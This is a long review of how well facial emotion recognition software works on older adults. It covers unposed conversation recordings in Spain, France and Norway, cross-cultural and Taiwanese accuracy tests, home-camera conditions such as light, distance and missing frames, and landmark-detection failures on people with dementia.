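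Researchers could easily test the general models on older faces by running the FACES photographs through several of them, with and without including the person's age, and comparing the results with Wang's. The main obstacle may be the FACES licence, which restricts sharing the pictures. Most of the strongest models run on their makers' servers, so testing them would mean sending the pictures there.

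## Spanish-speaking older adults in conversation: culture and spontaneous expression

The audit and the retraining experiments both tested software on posed photographs from one Berlin studio. A camera at home films unposed faces, often in mid-sentence, and most of the people it might record live outside Germany. In January 2025, López Camuñas and colleagues published a test of ready-made software on the unposed faces of older Spanish speakers in conversation.

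### A coach on a screen and an interviewer in the room

Most of the recordings came from EMPATHIC, a European project to build a virtual coach, an animated figure on a computer screen that talks to older people who live independently. *The EMPATHIC Project* (Gordeeva, 2021) explains that the coach was meant to sense emotional states without attaching anything to the person and to adapt its responses, partly to prevent loneliness. The 78 Spanish participants, 54 women and 24 men, were all 65 or over, and each had two conversations on topics such as leisure and nutrition. They believed the coach ran by itself, but a researcher in another room was controlling it.

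The team recorded the second set itself. Sixteen people aged 62 and over, 13 of them women, talked to a human interviewer about food, music and books. Their average age was 77, and they came from a health centre that runs groups for isolated older people. Nobody had yet labelled the expressions in these interviews, so the team could check the software's accuracy only on the coach recordings.

The researchers used three kinds of software. Two small networks trained on AffectNet sorted each video frame into one of eight expressions (the six basic emotions, contempt and neutral). A smile detector gave each run of 16 frames a score from 0 to 1. Because talking can look like smiling, the team counted a smile only when the score was above 0.85, a threshold it chose by watching webcam footage. A language model trained on Spanish social media posts classified the participants' words as positive,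 neutral or negative.

Two native annotators in each country labelled the coach recordings, watching the videos with the sound off (Palmero, deVelasco and colleagues, 2023, *Exploring Emotion Expression Recognition in Older Adults Interacting with a Virtual Coach*). They first watched up to a minute of each person to learn how the face normally looked. Then they marked where each expression began and ended and labelled it sad, angry, surprised, happy, pensive or "other". Anything they left unmarked counted as neutral. The project kept only the frames on which both annotators agreed, discarding about 8 per cent. In Spain, their agreement after correcting for chance was 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement.

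López Camuñas and colleagues compared faces with words one utterance at a time. If an utterance had a sentiment score of 0.6 and contained three smile scores, they counted the 0.6 three times, once for each smile score. Long utterances therefore weigh more than short ones in the results.

### Thinking faces labelled sad

The software and the annotators mostly agreed on happiness, but the software often labelled neutral faces sad. It had no category for "pensive", so it usually labelled pensive faces sad or neutral.

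Palmero and colleagues report final labels for 1.9 million frames of the Spanish participants. None of these frames is labelled sad, and about a tenth are labelled pensive. Measured against these labels, every "sad" that the software produced was a false alarm. A coach that acted on it might offer sympathy to someone who was only trying to remember something.

The software may have been right in some cases. "Neutral" included expressions too faint to pass the annotators' threshold, and a frame that only one annotator thought sad would have dropped out. Other annotators, who listened to the sound without the video, heard sadness in 151 of about 40,000 Spanish speech segments, but that is 0.4 per cent and cannot account for an error described as frequent in the study. All of these labels also record what observers perceived, which may differ from how the participants felt.

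Wang found the same error when models trained on AffectNet labelled the neutral faces of older Germans, so age and the training pictures are enough to explain it. Spanish habits of expression may not contribute to it at all, even though the software learned mostly from the faces of people from other cultures.

### Smiles, words and tone of voice

Detected smiles were almost unrelated to whether people were saying something positive. Human annotators rated the words as positive in 34.0 per cent of the moments when the detector found a smile and in 33.3 per cent of the moments when it didn't. López Camuñas and colleagues suggest that people smile at a coach out of courtesy or to show that they are following, which is plausible in a polite conversation about food.

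The human labels for the same recordings show a rather different pattern. Palmero and colleagues had separate annotators label the voice, so their figures can be used to check how often face and voice matched. When the Spanish annotators labelled a face happy, the listeners labelled the voice pleased or amused in 51 per cent of cases, compared with about 2 per cent of speech overall. The corresponding figures are 21 per cent in France and 40 per cent in Norway. The Spanish figure rests on a few hundred overlapping three-second segments, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

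So smiles did go with something, and two explanations could reconcile the results. Smiles may follow the tone of voice more than the words, because people can say something favourable about fish without sounding pleased. Alternatively, the detector may have reported too many smiles. It was 77 per cent accurate on its own test videos, and the annotators labelled fewer than 1 per cent of Spanish frames as happy. Suppose that 1,000 moments contain 10 real smiles, and the detector catches 8 of them but wrongly flags 3 per cent of the other 990 moments. It would report about 38 smiles, about 30 of them false, and any real link between smiles and words would shrink to about a fifth of its size. The annotators may have left some polite smiles unmarked, which would make the detector look worse than it was.

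A camera would also miss much of the emotion labelled in the voice. When Spanish participants sounded pleased, their faces were neutral 71 per cent of the time and happy only 19 per cent.

Participants used more negative language in interviews with a human than in conversations with the coach. With the coach, the language model rated less than 10 per cent of the words negative, whatever expression the face software had assigned. In the interviews, it rated 28.4 per cent of the words spoken with a "sad" face negative and 20.5 per cent positive. López Camuñas and colleagues attribute the difference to the presence of a person. It could equally be due to age, since the interview participants were nearly eight years older on average, or to the questions, since the team had designed 43 of the 107 interview clips to bring out mild emotion.

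### Differences between individuals

Some participants' faces scored 0.6 to 0.8 for happiness through much of the conversation, while others stayed between 0.3 and 0.5. Smile scores varied even more, with some people at 0.8 to 1.0 and others at 0.2 to 0.4. With the threshold at 0.85, the detector would count the high scorers as smiling much of the time and the low scorers as hardly ever smiling. The word-rating software's agreement with the human labels also varied by person, from 25 per cent of utterances for one participant to 80 per cent for another.

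Palmero and colleagues found this variation when they trained a network on the EMPATHIC recordings, repeatedly holding back a tenth of the participants for testing. The network's average accuracy on faces during speech had a standard deviation of 6.2 points across different test groups, but only about 0.05 points when they retrained it for the same group. Much of what a buyer would want to know is therefore how well such a product works on one particular person, which an average doesn't show.

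The annotators had a minute of video to learn each person's usual face, but the software did not. This difference may explain part of the disagreement between the annotators and the software.

### The same coach in three countries

López Camuñas and colleagues did not include younger Spanish speakers or older people from another country, so their study cannot separate the effects of culture from those of age, talking, or faults in the software. To isolate culture, researchers would need young and older people from at least two countries doing the same task, with annotators from each country labelling all the participants.

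The complete EMPATHIC recordings allow a partial comparison between cultures, because 44 French and 31 Norwegian participants talked to the same coach. The percentages below come from the project's published counts.

| | Spain | France | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average age | 69.5 | 73.5 | 74.8 |
| Face labelled happy | 0.6% | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Face labelled pensive while speaking | 17.6% | 16.1% | 15.9% |
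| Face labelled pensive while silent | 1.6% | 2.9% | 5.1% |
| Face labelled sad | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Voice labelled pleased or amused | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.3% |

French participants' faces were labelled "happy" almost seven times as often as Spanish participants' faces, although the two groups sounded pleased equally often. This could reflect a real cultural difference, as French participants might follow different norms for showing emotion and smile more readily at a stranger or a machine.

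However, each country also had its own two video annotators. If the French pair counted fainter smiles than the Spanish pair did, the numbers would look the same even without a real difference between the speakers. To try to prevent this, the project had annotators from all three countries compare their labels for a small set of videos, but Palmero and colleagues still mention differences in annotation as a possible reason for some of the gaps. Having the French and Spanish annotators label each other's videos would largely show whether they applied different standards.

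The rates for pensive faces make me doubt a simple cultural explanation. The rates are nearly identical in the three countries while people were speaking but differ threefold while people were silent. A pensive face is probably easy to spot in someone searching for a word. It is hard to tell from a neutral face when someone is quietly waiting for the coach to reply, so annotators may disagree more.

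Results from the network that Palmero and colleagues trained give some support to the universalist view. The network distinguished only neutral, happy and pensive faces, and it generally read them more accurately when trained on data from all three countries together. Accuracy for French participants improved most during speech. With voices, by contrast, adding Spanish and Norwegian recordings reduced accuracy for French speakers by up to 4.1 points. The researchers suggest that vocal expression of emotion depends more on language and culture than facial expression does. Although three western European countries are an easy test of universality, the improvement with faces is what one would expect if people there make much the same expressions.

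The network was moderately accurate, averaging 68 per cent across the three categories during speech when it used the face alone. Guessing would score 33 per cent. Adding the voice and the movements of the eyes and head raised the average to 73 per cent. Eye and head movements alone identified 74 per cent of pensive moments, compared with 58 per cent for the face, which makes sense because people often look away when they think.

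These averages give a rare expression as much weight as a common one. In 1,000 frames of speech, about 810 would be neutral. The best version would mislabel about 190 of these as happy or pensive, while correctly identifying about 130 happy and pensive frames. It would never label a neutral face as sad, but it also could not detect real sadness, because the recordings contained no examples to learn from.

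### Faces outside Europe

For older people in East Asia, the most direct evidence comes from Taiwan. In *The cross-race effect in automatic facial expression recognition violates measurement invariance*, Li, Yeh and Huang (2023) tested FaceReader, a popular commercial program, and DeepFace, a free one, on two Western and two Taiwanese sets of posed photographs. They kept only pictures on which at least 90 per cent of human raters agreed. FaceReader was right on 99.6 per cent of the Western faces and 89 per cent of the Taiwanese ones, even though they used its East Asian setting for the Taiwanese faces. DeepFace scored 87.1 and 76.5 per cent.

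The Taiwanese sets included older people, and both programs did worse on them. FaceReader's accuracy fell from 91.8 per cent on younger Taiwanese faces to 77.3 per cent on older ones, and DeepFace's from 79.9 to 61.0 per cent. FaceReader's results by expression were:

| Expression | Western adults | Younger Taiwanese | Older Taiwanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 100% | 96% | 91% |
| Surprise | 100% | 94% | 92% |
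| Anger | 98% | 86% | 25% |
| Sadness | 100% | 64% | 29% |

The last two figures in the right-hand column are very poor, but they are based on only 12 photographs of angry faces and seven of sad ones. Most of the older faces probably also came from one of the two Taiwanese sets, the one introduced in *East Asian Young and Older Adult Perceptions of Emotional Faces*, which has 41 older and 20 young people. Both programs did worse on that set overall, so some of the apparent age effect could come from the photographs. FaceReader also has a setting for older people, which was not used in the test.

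Neither Western set included older adults, so the study cannot show whether the software's accuracy falls more with old age in Taiwan than in Europe. Among younger people, who are easier to compare, the accuracy gap is largest for sadness.

Li and colleagues think the programs were trained on too few East Asian and older faces. That is likely, though they did not examine the training pictures. They also reject differences in bone structure as a cause, because the programs did equally well on men and women even though men's features are more pronounced. This is a weak argument, since faces differ between populations in ways that they don't differ between the sexes.

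Experiments with human viewers help to separate the effects of appearance and culture. Reyes, Segal and Moulson (2018), in *An investigation of the effect of race-based social categorization*, showed posed expressions to South Asian and White Canadians who all lived in Toronto. Both groups read the South Asian faces better, rather than each doing better with its own. Ethnicity alone therefore did not produce the usual own-group advantage among people who share a culture. When cultures differ, the advantage does appear, but training seems to remove it easily. In *Learning emotional dialects*, British participants at first read expressions from their own culture better than those from another, but after training they read both equally well.

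In a third experiment, *Own Race Eye-Gaze Bias for All Emotional Faces*, 89 Asian viewers recognised fear about 15 points better on White faces than on Asian ones, and neutral expressions about nine points better. Only sadness was easier for them to recognise on Asian faces. If Asian viewers also do better with White faces, the people in those photographs may simply have posed more clearly. Li and colleagues' 90 per cent rule was a sensible precaution against this, but it may not remove the problem entirely.

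Universalists can accept nearly all of these results, because they expect groups to differ in how strongly and how often they show the same basic expressions. *The Change of Expression Configuration Affects Identity-Dependent Expression Aftereffect* argues for a strong form of this view, in which viewers can tell the six basic expressions apart on faces of any race, and an advantage for one's own group generally appears only with subtle or very brief expressions. The Asian participants in that experiment always recognised the expressions on Caucasian faces, which were strong and carefully selected. Happiness fits this account well, since both the software and the human viewers recognised it in every population described here.

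People chatting or sitting in an armchair mostly make subtle expressions, and these are the expressions on which groups differ. Group differences therefore matter for a product that reads faces at home, even if the universalists are right.

The cultural background of the people who write the labels also matters. *Older adults have difficulty decoding emotions from the eyes*, a study of young and older adults in New Zealand and Singapore, found that older viewers had more trouble than younger ones reading emotion from the eyes, and that Singaporeans had more trouble than New Zealanders reading it from the mouth. A network trained on one group's labels will learn to repeat that group's mistakes. EMPATHIC's use of native annotators was a reasonable way to address this, but it made the countries harder to compare.

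### Posed, provoked and unprompted faces

Before the EMPATHIC recordings, the best-known collection of unposed older faces was *ElderReact* (2019), which has 1,323 video clips of 46 people reacting to things that researchers expected to stir emotion. Observers labelled each clip for the six basic emotions. Models trained on another age group did not work well on these faces, which agrees with what Wang later found in photographs. Palmero and colleagues caution that the people in the clips may have exaggerated their reactions because of the nature of the videos. If so, their expressions fall somewhere between posed and everyday ones. Unlike the coach recordings, ElderReact includes sad and angry faces that models can learn from, but these may be livelier than the faces of someone at home.

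*ERIT Lightweight Multimodal Dataset for Elderly Emotion Recognition and Multimodal Fusion Evaluation* (2024) converted ElderReact into still frames with transcripts so that general-purpose models such as GPT-4o could process them with little computation. Still frames are convenient for testing but leave out movement. Palmero and colleagues attribute their own network's difficulty with pensive faces to a lack of movement information.

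Age may also change the expression itself. *Facial age affects emotional expression decoding* reports that older adults in one study showed sadness mainly by lowering their heads, while younger adults also lowered their brows, though both groups felt equally sad. Software that looks for lowered brows in a cropped picture of the face would tend to miss sadness in older adults. It is unclear whether this difference comes from ageing or from when those people grew up, so it might not hold for the next generation.

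Kim, Kwak and colleagues found that depressive symptoms showed in different parts of the face when the same older people posed expressions and when they reacted spontaneously. When participants copied expressions from photographs, the downward pull at the corners of the mouth distinguished those with more depressive symptoms. When they watched films, the signs moved to the inner brows, and the lower face became less active. A program trained on the posed faces would therefore analyze the wrong half of the face when people reacted spontaneously.

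None of the conversation studies can say how well spontaneous expressions match feelings, because observers supplied the labels. The German film experiment described earlier did ask. *Emotion induction in young and old persons on watching movie segments* gives these averages for its 28 older participants, who rated each feeling from 1 to 7 while FaceReader scored the matching expression from 0 to 1:

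| Film | Feeling | Own rating, before and after | Software score, before and during |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Harry Met Sally* | Happiness | 2.6 → 4.4 | 0.05 → 0.20 |
| *Dangerous Minds* | Sadness | 2.0 → 3.4 | 0.07 → 0.08 |
| *Schindler's List* | Anger | 1.3 → 5.3 | 0.15 → 0.18 |
| *Trainspotting* | Disgust | 1.9 → 4.5 | 0.05 → 0.09 |

The older adults' faces showed amusement but hardly showed the other feelings. The scene from *Schindler's List* in which a camp commander shoots prisoners from his balcony raised their reported anger by four points on a seven-point scale, but their angry-face score rose by only 0.03. The younger group's reported anger rose less, by 2.9 points, but their angry-face score rose more, by 0.07. Individual scores varied so widely that this difference in face scores is weak evidence by itself.

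It does fit a pattern that Sato and Saito (2024) describe in *Weak subjective–facial coherence as a possible emotional coping in older adults*. They found only three studies comparing how closely facial muscles follow feelings in young and older adults. Two, both of which Sato and Saito had worked on, found a weaker link in older people. In one, electrodes measured the muscle that lowers the brow while participants watched films and rated how pleasant or unpleasant they felt. Frowning went with unpleasant feelings at both ages, but less closely in the older group. The third found no age difference, but it had asked how aroused people felt, which tends to show less on the face.

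Sato and Saito speculate that a weaker link between facial expressions and feelings helps older people cope with emotion. Frowning is one of the main signs software uses to detect distress. If, for whatever reason, it reflects feelings less closely in old age, better training pictures will not compensate for that.

There is little evidence on whether this varies with culture. Sato and Saito's review includes a 2000 study in which younger and older Chinese Americans and European Americans watched emotional films. The older participants reported weaker feelings than the younger ones, but the two age groups did not differ in how much emotion their faces showed. All the participants lived in the United States, so the study is a weak guide to older people in China.

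A newer collection, *MECO* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026), uses participants' ratings of their own emotions as its labels. The team, based mainly at Nanjing Medical University, filmed older adults watching emotional videos, recorded other signals at the same time, and assessed the participants' cognition. Developers can use recordings like these to test whether software detects what an older person feels, as well as whether it agrees with an observer. However, the recordings were made in a laboratory with videos chosen to provoke a reaction, and a person at home gives a camera much less evidence of emotion.

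## A camera across the room: light, distance and head angle

The older people who talked to the EMPATHIC coach looked at a screen, which probably kept their faces towards the camera. In a living room, people look at the television, a visitor or their knitting, and a camera on a shelf films whatever part of the face is in view. *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults* (Yamamoto, Mayer and colleagues, May 2026) came closer to these conditions. The researchers filmed older people talking to a robot and to a person, using a video camera set up in the room, and analysed the recordings with free software.

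### Thirty-five people and a robot

The participants were 27 women and eight men with normal cognition, all aged 70 or over, with an average age of 77.9. Each spent about an hour in the room and had two conversations in random order, one with a stranger and one with Navel, a humanoid robot 72 centimetres tall. Navel followed a script, and an operator in another room chose its replies. A radar sensor measured heart rate from small movements of the chest.

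Yamamoto and colleagues used face software from OpenCV, a free programming library. One program found the face and another gave it one of the usual seven emotion labels. Their description matches a model listed on Hugging Face's *Progressive Teacher* page as 88.27 per cent accurate on RAF-DB, the set of internet photographs in which few people are over 70. They report no accuracy check on their own participants.

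For 31 people, they had recordings of both conversations:

| Label | With the robot | With the person |
|---|---|---|
| Happy at the start | 21 people | 22 people |
| Happy more than half the time | 14 | 13 |
| Sad or disgusted less than a quarter of the time | 25 | 23 |

None of the differences was significant, and the researchers concluded that participants had accepted the robot as a conversation partner. They also write that more than half of the participants smiled for most of the session, but their count for the robot is 14 out of 31.

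The paper does not report how many frames contained a usable face. It says only that four of the 70 conversations were missing, because participants did not face the camera or the camera failed. A conversation could still count as recorded if the participant looked down for half of it, and the percentages would then describe only the other half.

When the researchers watched the videos, they found that "sad" and "disgust" often appeared while people were trying to understand a question or think of an answer. They concluded that these labels mostly showed concentration, which is probably right and agrees with what happened to thinking faces in the EMPATHIC recordings. But they do not describe a similar check on the "happy" labels, which support their main conclusion. The software labelled one participant "happy" for 98 per cent of the conversation with the robot, an unusually long time to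 smile.

The detailed counts are another reason for caution, because the label depended much more on the person than on whom they were talking to. Twelve of the 31 people were labelled "happy" more than half the time with both partners and 16 with neither, so only three changed category. Some people do smile more than others, but a mouth that turns up at rest or a seat at a particular angle to the camera would produce the same pattern. The questionnaire is better evidence about the robot. Nearly everyone found it friendly, but few wanted to touch it or have its attention.

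### How a room spoils the picture

In dim light, a camera has to lengthen the exposure, which smears movement, or amplify the signal, which adds grain. The detector may then find no face. Light from one side casts shadows that software can mistake for muscle movements. *More than just smiling*, a study of positive expressions, raises this concern and compares FaceReader with human coders on 25 action units. The researchers kept only the ten units on which the software and the coders agreed well enough. A reading lamp beside an 82-year-old's chair casts shadows in the folds on the far side of her face, so side light may well cause more errors at her age.

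Distance shrinks the face. Wu, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-FER*, tested expression software for robots, using a camera with a 90-degree field of view. If its picture is 1,920 pixels wide, it spans two metres of the room for every metre of distance. A face 15 centimetres wide therefore covers:

pixels = 1,920 × 0.15 / (2 × distance in metres) = 144 / distance

That gives 144 pixels across the face at one metre, 48 at three and 29 at five. At three metres each pixel covers about three millimetres of skin, so a mouth corner that drops by three millimetres moves by a single pixel. Enlarging the face to 224 pixels matches the network's input size but does not restore the lost detail.

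Levelling the eyes in the picture does not correct for a head that is turned, which hides the far cheek and mouth corner, or one that is bowed. Bowing brings the brows closer to the eyes in the picture, much as a frown does, and a camera on a high shelf has the same effect on an upright head. The robot Navel stands slightly below the eye level of a seated adult, so people may have bowed their heads more when facing it than when facing the human partner. FaceReader fits a model to the face and estimates how good the fit is, which can give some warning of a poor picture. In *Automated facial expression measurement in a longitudinal sample of 4- and 8-month-olds*, that estimate was related to the accuracy of the infant version's labels.

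The effect of covering a face depends on which part is hidden. In *Identifying individual facial expressions by deconstructing a neural network* (2016), researchers painted over parts of a face in skin colour. A network's happiness score fell sharply when they covered the mouth but sometimes rose when they covered the eyes. A hand or blanket over the mouth could therefore hide a smile while leaving visible the forehead lines that software tends to mistake for sadness. Glasses leave the mouth visible but hide the brows and reflect the lamp or the television.

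Speech stretches, rounds and opens the lips, so a single frame taken during an "ee" can look like a smile. Movement over several frames would help tell the two apart, but Palmero and colleagues analysed the EMPATHIC videos one frame at a time because slow connections and frames lost in transfer could make fine movements unreliable.

### Measured losses

Two studies tested the same network, POSTER++, on altered versions of the RAF-DB test pictures. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Occlusion in FER*, covered part of each picture with artificial masks and also picked out the photographs in which something already hid part of the face. Wang, Zhang and Sankaranarayana (2024), in *LLDif*, darkened the pictures with photo-editing software.

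| RAF-DB test pictures | Accuracy of POSTER++ |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 92.2% |
| 10% covered | 89.5% |
| 20% covered | 87.0% |
| Naturally covered faces | 87.0% |
| 30% covered | 82.2% |
| Darkened | 80.8% |

Designing networks for these conditions helped only a little. The network built for covered faces scored 84.0 per cent with 30 per cent covered, and the one built for the dark scored 82.3 per cent on the darkened pictures. The darkened collection also includes 12,271 training pictures. If POSTER++ was trained on those, a network trained only on well-lit faces would probably do worse.

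Low resolution did less damage until the faces became tiny. Wu and colleagues shrank pictures from a second collection, FERPlus, and an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 85.7 per cent at half size to 82.5 per cent at a fifth and 72.5 per cent at an eighth. On RAF-DB, accuracy fell by 8.3 points between half size and an eighth. By their scale, a face at an eighth is about 12 pixels wide, which the formula above equates to a person more than 11 metres away. Distance alone should therefore matter less than poor light in an ordinary living room.

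But a photograph shrunk by computer is cleaner than real footage of a distant face, which also has grain and motion blur. In the team's video test, where the face shrank to about 27 pixels, the three methods changed their label from one frame to the next 10 to 20 per cent of the time. Some of those changes may have been real, but a face rarely changes expression several times a second.

The clearest recent figures on head angle come from face recognition, which identifies people rather than reading their expressions. In *Let the Gallery Learn Itself* (2026), a conventional system's accuracy fell to between 63 and 68 per cent as heads turned away from the camera. In a separate test at 45 degrees, accuracy was 59 per cent with one stored photograph per person and 100 per cent after the researchers added a side view. Expression software might lose more or less accuracy, but the result suggests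 that a personal baseline should include the face from several angles. For expressions, *Emotion Detection and Music Recommendation System* (2025), a small project using DeepFace, recommends sitting directly in front of the camera and no more than 76 centimetres away, but gives no accuracy figures to support this.

General-purpose models may instead read too little emotion in a face. *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* found that most of their errors came from blurry faces, which they tended to label "neutral". A carer using such a model would get fewer false alarms but miss more distress.

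These conditions can also occur together in real rooms. If the losses in accuracy multiplied, POSTER++ would classify about 72 per cent of faces correctly when they were both dark and 30 per cent covered. None of these studies reports results by age, so they don't show whether bad light reduces accuracy more for older faces than for young ones.

### Cropping, image quality and wrinkles

Wang compared young and older faces in the audit of five models, but only in studio photographs. The detector found a face in all 2,052 pictures, but its boxes were about 9 per cent larger on older people, and the looser crop might have put older faces at a disadvantage. To check, Wang cropped every face again with margins of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 of the box and reran all five models.

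The RAF-DB models turned out to be extremely sensitive to the crop, even on young faces:

| RAF-DB model | Young faces, margin 0 | Young faces, margin 0.3 | Recall for happiness, margin 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLA | 61.5% | about 36% | 62% |
| POSTER++ | 74.3% | about 40% | 0% |
| QCS | 77.7% | about 34% | 0% |

These are losses of 26, 34 and 44 points. Two models that had recognised almost every smile recognised none once the picture included more hair and background. The AffectNet models' scores changed by only about 5 points. The robot study's software may share this weakness, since its published score also comes from RAF-DB. A developer could cause the same failure by replacing one face detector with another, without changing the expression network.

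Cropping did not explain the age gap, however. Averaged over the five models, the gap stayed between 12.0 and 14.2 points at every margin.

Wang then adjusted for brightness, contrast, colourfulness, the amount of detail and the size of the face. The odds of an error were 1.8 to 3.2 times as high on an older face as on a young one before the adjustment, depending on the model, and 1.5 to 3.4 times as high afterwards. Wang also sorted the pictures into thirds on each quality measure, and found a gap of 9 to 20 points in every third. So image quality does not explain the gap in FACES. But the studio lighting was the same for everyone, so the test covers only small differences in quality, and we can't tell from it how the models would do on a face lit by a single lamp.

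Wang left out the variance of the Laplacian, a common measure that is supposed to detect blur. It measures how much the differences between neighbouring pixels vary across the picture, and blurred pictures score lower than ones with sharp edges. But wrinkles are sharp edges too, and the median score was 245 for older faces and 129 for young ones, although the same studio had photographed both.

This matters for any product that throws away blurred frames. Suppose a developer tests the camera on young colleagues and rejects frames that score below 100. A typical young face would fail after losing 22 per cent of its score, while a typical older face could lose 59 per cent and still pass. The filter would therefore let through blurred frames of the older people the product was designed for. The developer could avoid this by setting each person's threshold from frames known to be in focus.

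### Better light and more cameras

A near-infrared lamp next to the lens lights the face evenly without disturbing anyone, which helps with darkness and side shadows. *Deep Learning-Based Real-Time Sequential Facial Expression Analysis Using Geometric Features* (2025) tested a landmark-based method in visible and near-infrared light without any extra processing. Landmarks suit both kinds of light because they depend less on how skin looks. A network trained on colour photographs would need a separate test in infrared, preferably on older faces, since skin and wrinkles look different in that light.

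Other sensors solve part of the problem. An event camera records only changes in brightness at each pixel. In demonstrations in *CS3D* (2025), it captured faces in a dim room where an ordinary camera worked poorly. But a woman sitting still in an armchair produces few changes to record. For *MISO* (2023), Chen and Fisher put a camera that also measures depth in older people's homes to detect long periods without movement. It worked well in dim rooms and with a flickering television, though it still needed some light. However, detecting that someone hasn't moved is much easier than reading their expression.

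Software can restore some of the detail in small faces. Wu and colleagues' program does this only for the parts of the face that help most with recognition. On FERPlus, it raised accuracy from 72.5 to 79.9 per cent for faces at an eighth of full size, but made no difference at half size. On a small computer of the kind used in robots, it took 85 milliseconds per face, compared with 15 for the ordinary network. Such a computer could keep up with a camera that takes one picture a second, so the video would not have to leave the home.

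The obvious way to handle a turned head is to add cameras. *Inter-subject correlation of audience facial expressions predicts audience engagement during theatrical performances* used several to film theatre audiences and kept whichever view of each face gave the most data. Theatregoers all face the stage, however, while a person at home may turn in any direction. If the software could read a face only when it pointed within 30 degrees of a camera, covering a full turn would take six cameras, one every 60 degrees, and even those would not help when the person bowed their head. Family carers interviewed for *Exploring the Needs and Requirements of Informal Caregivers of Older Adults* already found that covering a home takes several cameras, and they opposed having them in bedrooms and bathrooms.

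### The frames that go missing

A home camera may capture a usable view of a face for only a small part of the time it records. *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell* (2026) describes a thermal camera that ran for 98 hours in an occupied bedroom with a desk, where a warm body was in view in only 10 per cent of frames. Even when a person is in view, software may not detect their face. In *Quantifying the efficacy of an automated facial coding software*, FaceReader detected a face in only about a quarter of everyday video of parents, filmed with head-mounted cameras. If both rates applied to a camera in one room, it would record about 36 minutes of usable video in 24 hours.

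The share of usable frames depends heavily on what people are doing. In *What's on your plate?*, 22 people ate and chatted in front of webcams, and the software lost an average of only 4 per cent of frames, but 38 per cent for one person. *The Effectiveness of Facial Expression Recognition in Detecting Emotional Responses*, a study of people with dementia, filmed them during finger exercises, which kept them facing the camera. If the camera stands beside the television, most of its usable frames will show someone watching television, and a change in the weekly average may reflect a change in the programmes.

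Missing frames do more harm when they depend on the person's mood. Researchers often exclude difficult recordings for good reasons. *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions* excluded three of 158 people because they seemed drowsy or often covered their faces. At home, a carer might want to know about both of these behaviours. One study described earlier found that older adults showed sadness mainly by lowering their heads, which also makes the face harder to read.

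Suppose the software labels every usable frame perfectly, and a woman's face is usable 60 per cent of the time in general but only 20 per cent of the time when she looks sad. For every 1,000 frames, the camera would record:

| | Truly looks sad | Usable sad frames | Other usable frames | Share reported as sad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 5% | 10 | 570 | 1.7% |
| Bad day | 25% | 50 | 450 | 10.0% |

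With the living-room camera's threshold of 15 per cent, the daughter would get no message on the bad day, even though her mother looked sad for a quarter of it. Recording for longer would not help, because the error is persistent. The software could also overestimate sadness. If the mother faces the camera only while doing her crossword under a bright lamp, most of the usable frames will show concentration, which the software may label sad.

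Discarding poor frames is better than labelling them with an emotion, but the manufacturer should tell the family how much video remains. "Sad today, based on 12 minutes at the dinner table" is more useful than "Sad today". Comparing one dinner with another would also remove some of the differences caused by activity. If the amount of usable video suddenly falls, someone should call the older person before assuming anything about her mood, because she may be keeping her head down or have moved her chair.

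## Faces changed by dementia, Parkinson's disease and stroke

Dementia, Parkinson's disease and stroke can change a person's face in ways that good light and a well-placed camera cannot correct for. All three become more common with age, so they affect many of the people for whom developers build emotion readers. The problems begin early, when the software looks for the corners of the eyes and mouth.

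### Finding the eyes and mouth

A Toronto group tested how well software locates facial landmarks in two studies of older adults with and without dementia. *Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Populations* (Taati, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) found that cognitive impairment affected the software's performance on faces seen from the front. *Limitations and Biases in Facial Landmark Detection* (Asgarian, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) then tested seven programs on the same 86 people and added side views.

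Forty-four of the participants were cognitively healthy, and 42 had dementia and lived in long-term care. Cameras filmed them lying on a bed, first at rest and then while a physiotherapist guided them through movements to find painful areas. The researchers took eight frontal pictures of each person, covering different levels of pain, and marked 68 points on every face by hand. They counted a program as successful if its points were off by less than 5 per cent of the face's diagonal. That is about a centimetre on a face 15 centimetres wide in a square frame, which is generous because a mouth corner may drop by only a few millimetres.

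The seven programs had an average failure rate of 20 per cent for healthy people and 36 per cent for people with dementia. The gap ranged from 8 to 22 percentage points and was wider around the mouth, eyes and nose than along the jaw and brows.

The researchers then retrained four of the programs on these older faces, always testing on a person left out of the training.

| Program | Healthy, before | Dementia, before | Healthy, after | Dementia, after |
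|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face Alignment Network | 81.5% | 61.9% | 96.0% | 90.2% |
| Active appearance model | 87.8% | 71.7% | 94.3% | 83.9% |
| Constrained local neural field | 71.9% | 63.4% | 87.8% | 75.9% |
| Coarse-to-fine shape searching | 80.1% | 65.8% | 56.5% | 36.9% |

Asgarian and colleagues conclude that retraining helps both people with dementia and healthy people but cannot reduce the gap between them. Their figures only partly support this, because the gap narrowed from 19.6 to 5.8 points for the Face Alignment Network, the newest of the four programs, and widened for the bottom two. Even the best program still failed on 10 per cent of pictures of people with dementia, compared with 4 per cent for healthy people. Much of its improvement came from the nose and jawline. Around the eyes, it became less accurate for both groups, and the gap grew from 3 to 7 points.

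The published significance levels probably overstate how certain the gap is, because eight pictures of one person are not eight independent tests. The cause of the gap is unknown, though missing dentures, an open mouth and stronger reactions to the physiotherapist could all have contributed. All seven programs are at least seven years old, so current ones may do better.

Side views were much harder for the programs. The four tested on them succeeded on 35 to 45 per cent of pictures of healthy people and 22 to 37 per cent of pictures of people with dementia.

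A misplaced landmark shifts or tilts the cropped image that goes into the expression network, and some of the networks Wang tested were very sensitive to cropping. In software that measures movement directly, the error can register as a facial movement that didn't happen.

### Muscle movements counted by people and by software

Coding action units ought to suit changed faces better than naming emotions, because it only describes which parts of the face moved. But coding by hand is slow. *Computer Mediated Automatic Detection of Pain-Related Behavior* (Prkachin and Hammal, 2021) gives the usual estimate as around 100 minutes of work per minute of video. At that rate, a trained coder would need 125 hours to code one day's 75 minutes of usable video from the living-room camera.

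Lautenbacher, Hassan and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Coding of Facial Expressions of Pain*, tested whether FaceReader 7 software could replace human coders. They used 400 five-second clips of 40 healthy adults with a painfully hot plate against one leg. Two certified coders recorded the facial muscle movements, with an agreement of 0.87. The researchers then compared the movements listed by the software and the coders for each clip, ignoring exact timing and strength.

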